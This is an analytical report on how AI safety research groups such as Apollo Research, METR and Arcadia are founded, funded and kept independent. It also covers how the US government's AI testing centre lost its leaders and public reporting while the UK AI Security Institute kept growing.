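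A fiscal sponsor's fee becomes harder to justify as a project grows. Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects* says that its fees for new projects typically start at 14%, which comes to $280,000 on a budget of $2 million, enough for a team to hire its own operations manager and pay an accountant. The tiered rates in Fiscal Sponsor Directory's *Rethink Charity*, an older listing for a different sponsor, would come to only $62,000 on the same budget. But Rethink Priorities does a lot for its fee. By the end of 2025, its team of five had completed 16 hiring rounds for its projects and obtained 32 work visas. A founder can't assume that a sponsor will say yes, since Rethink Priorities had by then received 195 enquiries about sponsorship and supported only 15 projects.

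Founders who want their own American charity set up a nonprofit corporation, appoint a board and send the tax agency, the IRS, a long application called Form 1023. In early 2026 the IRS was deciding 80% of these within 191 days, or just over six months. A shorter form took 22 days, but a group that pays even one full-time researcher will normally be too big to use it. According to the IRS's *Applying for exemption*, the agency may speed up a case if the group would struggle to keep operating without a grant that depends on the decision. Nonprofit Issues' *How do we acknowledge gifts when IRS hasn't recognized name change?* says the IRS no longer has enough people to do its ordinary work efficiently, so founders can't count on a quick answer. The wait matters much more than the filing fee, which *Instructions for IRS Form 1023* puts at $600 for 2025.

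The group can hire people while it waits if it has a donor who doesn't need the approval. It can also apply while a sponsor employs its staff, so that the wait delays its work very little.

In England and Wales, founders can register a company in days and start a payroll soon afterwards. Charitable status takes longer because the Charity Commission has to approve the charity's purposes. A charity normally can't pay its trustees a salary, so a founder who wants to be paid usually has to work for a board they don't sit on, which reduces their control over the charity.

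### Starting inside another organisation

METR, then called ARC Evals, spent about its first 17 months inside a host organisation, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), before becoming a standalone nonprofit. ARC Evals described this time as an "incubation period". Its work was largely separate from the rest of ARC's, so it could leave without splitting up a shared research team.

Arcadia Impact's alignment team had an even faster start. Arcadia already worked with AISI through LASR Labs when it applied for a grant from AISI's Alignment Project. It promised to hire researchers who would work with AISI's alignment team. Andrew Draganov, then a LASR participant, helped with the application. Once AISI approved the grant, Arcadia began hiring and asked Coefficient Giving for more money to pay for computing.

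When Draganov and Erin Robertson published *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* on 5 June 2026, their team of eight had three main projects: trying to write documents that fully describe a model's behaviour, testing whether debate between AI systems helps people supervise them, and trying to automate alignment research. They say building the team took four months, but this probably excludes the wait for the grant, since hiring started only after AISI had agreed to pay.

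The AI Security Institute offers grant recipients up to £1 million and can provide an experienced alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project, a combination few new teams get from one funder.

Draganov and Robertson warn that parts of their experience may not transfer. They say that hiring seven researchers who all start at once is highly unusual, and that Draganov's background affects how repeatable their approach is. Arcadia's existing relationship with AISI seems at least as important. A founder without one would be asking a government institute to fund a team that did not exist yet. Robertson was also working part-time for Coefficient Giving by June and was about to join it full-time. She disclosed this, and it does not mean the team got favourable treatment, but most founders don't have a colleague at a major funder.

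Other founders could copy Arcadia's order of steps. It used a charity that already had a bank account and payroll, secured the money, and only then made job offers. However, the host charity can change its mind, and the team also depends on AISI for its funding and closest collaborators.

### Apollo's long stay with its sponsor

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 under the sponsorship of Rethink Priorities and planned to separate from it after six to 12 months. Apollo had not chosen a legal form but was already considering a public benefit corporation.

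Apollo Research's own American charity, the Apollo Research AI Foundation, gained nonprofit status in the last quarter of 2024, about 18 months after the launch. That December, Apollo said it would leave its sponsor, Rethink Priorities, in the next quarter, and that the move would give it more autonomy, lower costs and a board suited to its work. But Rethink Priorities was still supporting Apollo in 2025, and when Apollo Research (2026) announced its new company on 20 January 2026, it said the departure was still under way. By then Apollo had been with its sponsor for 32 months, although the stay was meant to last at most a year.

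The announcement gives no reason for the delay. Perhaps Apollo decided during 2025 that it wanted to be a company, and moving everyone into the new charity first would have meant they changed employer twice. The delay doesn't seem to have harmed the research. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 and became a regular tester for the big AI companies while another charity handled its legal affairs. Its chief operating officer, Chris Akin, says in a testimonial for the sponsor that the arrangement let Apollo launch much faster than it could have alone.

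Apollo's history supports the opening section's guess that a new organisation can start under another organisation's legal status and get its own later. Waiting for its own approval before hiring anyone could delay a group by half a year or more.

### How a short runway slows hiring

Apollo had more trouble with money than with paperwork. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* (2023) records a first grant of $1,535,480 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In comments on its *Apollo Research* page on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects, Apollo listed about $500,000 more from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and under $200,000 from others. This was enough to keep the existing team for about a year, but Apollo thought it could productively spend $5 million to $7 million in that time.

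Its popularity led several funders to assume that somebody else had already filled the funding gap, or to give less because they expected others to give more. Manifund's donors eventually contributed about $329,000, of which $300,000 came in two donations.

Apollo then estimated a total cost of $200,000 a year per person, including computing, office space, pensions and visas. Eight people would cost $1.6 million, or nearly $1.9 million if a sponsor took 14% of donations. Apart Research, another AI safety nonprofit, budgeted only $954,800 for eight full-time staff and their projects, including 11% for indirect costs and sponsorship. *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding?* reports that it was trying to raise this in 21 days and might otherwise have to close or shrink drastically. Apollo said that Redwood Research, an older safety group, had started with $10 million and received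 another $10 million after a year.

Runway is the number of months an organisation can keep operating on the money it holds. In the second half of 2024, Apollo Research had nine months of runway on average and tried never to go below six. Hiring can take an organisation below that minimum. Suppose it has 15 staff, nine months of runway and no new income, and it advertises five jobs. A hiring round took Apollo about three months, from the advert to the first day. After three months, the organisation would have enough money to pay 15 people for six months, or 20 people for four and a half. At $200,000 per person per year, it would have to raise $1.5 million to get back to nine months with 20 staff, which is almost as much as Apollo's whole first grant from Open Philanthropy.

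This helps explain why Apollo lost candidates to industry in its first year. The experienced people it most needed were the most likely to turn it down. Apollo said they would be easier to hire if it had more than ten months of runway, and that its salaries were then between a tenth and a half of those at the big AI companies. A software engineer at Anthropic's London office could earn £250,000 to £420,000 before shares.

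Raising money also took time from the people who were supposed to lead the research. By its first anniversary, Apollo Research had money from seven philanthropic sources and two commercial contracts. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* records a further $2,178,700, but in December 2024 Apollo was still looking for donors who would commit at least $1 million a year. A founder spends far less time raising $2 million for two years from one donor than from eight who each give $250,000.

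Short grants let funders stop paying for a project that is going badly. More money in 2023 might also have made Apollo's overambitious projects bigger. A reasonable compromise is a year's money in the bank and an early decision about the next year. Rethink Priorities tries to hold at least 12 months of funding in each area, partly because its funders tend to work on annual cycles.

### Apollo becomes a company

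In 2023 Apollo said that whether it became a company would depend partly on how much philanthropic money was available. It still did not have enough by the end of 2024, which is probably one reason it became a company. In its announcement, Apollo instead emphasised that demand for its research and tests was growing fast and that a nonprofit would find it hard to keep up. It also expects AI safety to become a large market and wants to influence how that market develops.

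As part of the conversion, Apollo hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to transfer, and the new company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. This protects donors, because otherwise investors could get for nothing what charitable money had paid for. The company raised its first investment in a round led by 50Y, a venture capital firm, and more people wanted to invest than it had room for. Donors still support the governance work and some of the research. Apollo had not yet decided what to do with the nonprofit, but promised to spend the nonprofit's remaining money on the same mission, perhaps by helping other people who work on evaluations.

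Apollo itself gave the best argument against relying on customers and investors. In 2023 it wrote that it would ideally be funded entirely by philanthropic or public money, and that trying to maximise profits from auditing would create "obvious perverse incentives". An evaluator that needs customers has a reason to judge them leniently. Investors may also prefer a product that sells to a study that embarrasses a large AI company, and this can affect which projects get staff without anyone giving an improper order.

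Apollo's main safeguard is a "mission" director, who must be independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been one of Apollo's official advisers. He holds one of three board seats, so the other two directors can outvote him, and Apollo mentions no veto. The next mission seat is the sixth, so mission directors would have one vote in five on a board of five and two in six on a board of six. A mission director can still ask awkward questions or resign publicly, which would embarrass a company whose business depends on trust, but a determined majority could go ahead anyway.

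Luthien, a much younger group, made the same change in 2026. It was still waiting for the IRS to approve its tax-deductible status, found grants too slow, and had a place on a San Francisco start-up programme that accepted only for-profit companies. Its founders hold shares with seven votes each, so if nobody else has such shares, they keep a majority of the votes as long as they own more than an eighth of the company. This protects Luthien's mission from investors but not from the founders. Its charter allows for a separate mission director, but Luthien has put off the appointment with no deadline.

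Being a public benefit corporation adds little protection by itself. In Delaware, where Luthien registered, directors of such a company must weigh its public purpose against shareholders' financial interests, but generally only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue them for failing to do so. A member of the public who relied on a misleading safety test could not enforce the company's promise.

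Apollo Research has been a company for less than a year, and its investors don't appear to have stopped it from doing public-interest work. It was still publishing research and policy proposals in the autumn, and its chief executive, Hobbhahn, told the US Senate that methods for detecting misaligned AI were getting worse. Apollo now lists him under monitoring and product as well as leadership, while Alexander Meinke is head of research, so Hobbhahn is clearly spending some of his time on the part of the company that has to make money. Investor pressure usually grows when a company needs its second or third round, and Apollo hasn't reached that point. A good test will be whether it publishes a damaging result about a company that pays for its monitoring product.

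### What METR's independence costs

METR has stayed a nonprofit and said in late 2025 that it had never accepted payment from a leading AI company for an evaluation. At that time it was still willing to accept gifts from those companies' employees, provided that they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by such employees or at their direction.

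This rule is expensive because many people who understand METR's work and can afford to support it are employed by those companies. METR also pays salaries close to those companies' without having any of their income. PulseAugur's *METR and RAND receive $38M from Audacious Project for AI safety evaluations* puts METR's share of its first large institutional grant at about $17 million. If its 33 technical and operations staff cost an average of $400,000 each (an assumption, but a reasonable one at those salaries), the whole grant would cover them for about 15 months.

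AI companies give METR free model access and computing credit. This gives them some influence over METR, though much less than paying its salaries would.

An organisation that refuses company money can still have its independence questioned. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, called for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that many of these organisations depend on donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and has long worried about AI. Some people also have ties to several organisations in the field. Rajiv Dattani, for example, is on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, used to work for OpenAI and for a philanthropic adviser.

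These connections don't show that any result is wrong. The donors' likely bias also differs from a company's, since a company that pays for a test would usually like its model to pass, while a donor who fears AI may be more interested in a test that the model fails. But several evaluators with the same donors could easily share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks. Money from outside this group of donors would help. UK AISI already helps fund METR, though the British government also wants AI companies to invest in Britain, so it is not an entirely neutral funder either.

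## Why can research capacity disappear faster than it was built?

Governments can withdraw support faster than most donors do. CAISSI, the US government's AI testing centre, published its first test of an unreleased model a year after its launch. In June 2026 officials told it to stop publishing, and by November it had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting informally to the White House. AISI, its British counterpart, launched in the same year but kept growing after the prime minister who created it left office.

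### From launch to threatened layoffs

The Biden administration announced the centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. It put the centre inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and voluntary standards. Elizabeth Kelly became director in February 2024. Paul Christiano, whose nonprofit had hosted METR, joined that spring as head of AI safety. The centre's budget was about $10 million a year.

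OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the centre test their models before release. The centre had needed nine months to get these agreements, while AISI, with the prime minister's help, had promises of access in its first month. In November, the centre published a joint test with AISI and set up a taskforce called TRAINS to test models for national security risks. The taskforce's first members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and ten national laboratories, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

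Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. This did not abolish the centre, but Kelly announced her departure in early February, and NIST's director had already left. Two weeks later the press reported that the government was about to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 staff. Meyer (2025) explained in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency* that the cuts were aimed at staff in their probationary period, which typically lasts a year in US agencies.

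Probation was a bigger problem for this centre than for most of NIST. It had had a director for only 12 months, so nearly everyone it had hired from outside government was still on probation. If a team hires at a steady pace and nobody leaves, the share of its staff on probation is 100% at one year, 50% at two years and 25% at four. A rule that targets staff on probation can therefore eliminate an agency's newest team, even if it looks neutral across the whole agency.

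The centre survived, but there is no reliable public count of how many people it lost. In Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), a former senior Commerce official predicted that the administration's dislike of the word "safety" might do little harm at first, but that seeing less of the most powerful models would be dangerous later.

### A year of fairly steady work

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, re-established the centre as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It changed its emphasis but carried on testing, though many people had expected it to switch from making AI safe to speeding it up. It published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek that September and another, of DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026.

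Four days after the second evaluation, the centre was expanding its testing agreements with AI companies, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). TRAINS had grown to more than ten agencies, and the administration's AI Action Plan had given the centre 17 tasks, from security research to analysis of foreign competitors.

Fifteen months after the threatened layoffs, the centre was small but apparently useful. It had kept its connections and was producing work that people outside government could read. Up to that point, it was a good example of an organisation surviving a shock.

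### How it lost its leaders and its public voice

The trouble with directors started in April 2026, when the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, and dropped him after four days. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that an official said the department had decided to go in another direction. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a different explanation from the Washington Post, that the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models, so the Post's explanation is easy to believe.

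Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent head within weeks but had not done so by November.

Meanwhile, Trump had signed an executive order on 2 June that changed who was in charge of testing. It invited companies to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before wider release. It also told the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. Some officials thought the order gave the centre's existing job to a new group.

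A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports while the government put the order into effect, though the centre would continue to test models privately. The Journal said the instruction came amid growing concern that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

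The concern is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker. But it does not justify stopping every report, because governments can leave out the dangerous details and still tell the public roughly what a model can do. AISI had already published its results on Anthropic's Mythos, one of the models causing the alarm.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to the White House asking it to let the centre publish where possible (Budd, 2026). The centre's reports had warned businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models, which anyone can download. Budd supported the NSA's involvement and wanted the two bodies to work together.

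### CAISSI in late 2026

On 29 September Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" as the government's preferred term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). By the next day its recruitment page, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, had the new name. The page described six teams, covering agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None of them was hiring, though outsiders could still apply to work with the applied systems team through a research associateship that another body runs.

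The administration then planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had apparently invited both men to help manage the centre six months earlier. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI.

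In November an Associated Press report carried by ABC News gave a slightly different account. According to two unnamed former officials, CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

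Both outcomes are possible, and the reports don't show which is more likely. Closeness to the prime minister helped AISI in 2023, but that arrangement was public and the team soon published its progress. Outsiders have no way to notice interference when an arrangement is informal and produces no public results.

CAISSI is still working. Its careers page describes voluntary tests of unreleased models, and Reuters reports that it has a role in the government's new testing framework. If other agencies use its private results, it may meet part of the definition of a functioning organisation. But a single instruction has clearly ended its usefulness to everybody else.

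### Why did AISI do better?

AISI faced one political test in July 2024, when Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, and another in February 2025, when ministers narrowed its remit and gave it its present name. It would no longer work on societal issues such as bias and disinformation, but it kept its chair, its testing and most of its research.

| Possible reason | AISI | CAISSI |
|---|---|---|
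| Size | About 200 staff | Six small teams, total not published |
| Money | £66 million a year, after £100 million at the start | $10 million a year |
| Links to security agencies | Strong | Strong, through TRAINS |
| Cross-party support | A new governing party kept it | Both parties in Congress back it |
| Useful output | Regular public tests | Public tests until mid-2026, private ones since |

Size and money are the obvious differences. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal from members of Congress, compares the centre's $10 million with $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for the whole agency. At the salaries assumed earlier, METR's technical and operations staff would cost $13.2 million a year, more than CAISSI's entire budget. A centre this small has few spare managers, so moving three senior people would hurt it far more than it would hurt AISI.

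CAISSI had not had its budget cut when the White House told it to stop publishing. Five years of guaranteed funding would have made its jobs more attractive and might have prevented some departures, but the staff would still have had to follow the instruction.

Links to security agencies may have helped the centre survive 2025, because they gave an administration that disliked "safety" a reason to keep it. Those links were less of an advantage a year later, when hacking had become the main worry. The NSA then had a better claim to the work than a standards agency did, and it was used to working in secret.

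Support from both parties in Congress did not prevent the decline either, nor did useful output, which officials restricted. The most important difference seems to be that British ministers still wanted a public testing institute and left experienced people in charge of it. Ian Hogarth and Oliver Ilott were both there before the election and stayed involved afterwards, so the new government did not have to find somebody who understood the organisation.

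AISI also faced an easier change of government. Labour did not oppose the idea of AI safety, whereas Trump's administration took office promising to undo much of what Biden had done on AI. Britain has not yet had a government hostile to AISI's work, so we don't know whether AISI's size would protect it from one. Two countries are not enough to separate these explanations, but AISI's record is weaker evidence of resilience than it first appears.

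### Would a law have protected CAISSI?

Ministers and officials created both institutes inside existing departments, without founding statutes. This made the institutes quick to launch and would also make them fairly easy to reorganise or close.

Congress has been trying to change this since 2024. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) reports that the committee passed a bill that September to set up such a centre by law, with endorsements from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The bill never became law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, introduced a new one, the AI Security and Innovation Act, on 18 June 2026. AIP's *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists five Republican and two Democratic co-sponsors. The committee approved the bill 29 to 0 a week after it was introduced.

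As of early August, Modern Action, a website that tracks bills, had recorded no further step after that vote. Unless the full House and the Senate both pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress.

The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called this insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, slightly more than AISI gets. He withdrew it because he could not yet say what the right figure was. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the funds.

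The committee's text has some useful protections and some large gaps:

- The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months of the bill becoming law.
- The centre could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice-president earns.
- Its director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council.
- Its publications would follow NIST's internal review procedures where practicable, but the director would decide whether to publish evaluations at all.
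- The law would expire after five years.

These provisions, from the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would make it harder for a president to abolish the centre. The hiring powers could also help a good deal, since 15 well-paid researchers would be a large addition to a small organisation. But the director could still keep every evaluation private, under pressure or otherwise. A requirement to publish a summary of each test, with an exception for dangerous details, would have done more to prevent what happened in June.

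A law also cannot make researchers stay. Congress could preserve CAISSI's name, budget and office for years after its best researchers had left.

### What leaves with the people

Capacity can disappear quickly partly because many researchers can leave at once, while their replacements are hired a few at a time. AISI usually hires two or three technical researchers a month, so it would need seven to ten months to replace 20 who left together, even if nobody else left and the newcomers needed no extra time to train.

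A team loses working relationships faster than it loses people. If three people leave a team of ten, only 21 of its 45 pairs of colleagues remain. If five leave, only ten pairs remain, so the team has lost half its people but more than three-quarters of what it knew about who works well together. Hiring five good replacements restores the headcount, but the director has to learn how well 35 new pairs work together.

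Much of a testing team's skill is also hard to write down. People learn by testing several models how to tell whether a strange result comes from the model or a broken test, and how long to keep trying before concluding that a model cannot do a task. Contacts are also personal. An agreement may give CAISSI the right to ask a company for help, but an experienced tester knows which engineer can fix a broken connection outside working hours.

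The table gives rough times for restoring each kind of capacity. They are inferences from the hiring times and early records of Apollo, METR and AISI, because no testing institute has yet lost most of its staff and publicly recovered. They apply if the government wants the centre back and pays for it.

| Capacity | What happens when many staff leave | Likely time to restore |
|---|---|---|
| Testing software | Stays, and AISI's Inspect is free | Days or weeks |
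| Published methods | Stay, but become outdated as models improve | Weeks to reuse, months to update |
| Company agreements | Stay while both sides want them | Weeks, or months if they need renegotiating |
| Junior researchers | Leave | Three to six months, longer with security checks |
| Research leads | Leave, often for better-paid jobs | Six months to over a year |
| Unwritten methods | Mostly leave | Six months to a year of regular testing |
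| Contacts in companies and agencies | Partly leave | Around a year |
| Public trust in the results | Fades when publication stops | One to two years of candid reports |

Some of these delays could overlap. Former staff might return, which would restore the capacities in several rows at once, and a new director could borrow testers from AISI or METR while hiring. CAISI has also probably kept more capacity than this worst case suggests. Its teams still exist, and the three officials bound for the White House would remain in government, where their old colleagues could consult them.

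CAISSI can employ only US citizens and wants them to work from its offices in Washington or San Francisco, close to AI companies that pay much more. Candidates would also have to consider that one director lasted four days and the next lasted three months. If the Washington Post is right about Burns, having worked at certain companies can end a career at CAISSI immediately, which rules out some of the people best qualified to lead the work.

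A departing team can make recovery easier by recording how it ran its tests, including the failed ones, and by introducing its successors to the people it dealt with. This takes weeks, so it is possible when somebody resigns with notice but not when an agency dismisses its newest staff in a day.

Permission to publish is the only thing the White House could restore immediately. CAISSI might have several months of finished evaluations ready to release. But readers would want to know who had chosen which ones to publish, and they would probably be more suspicious of a favourable report on an American model than they would have been a year earlier.
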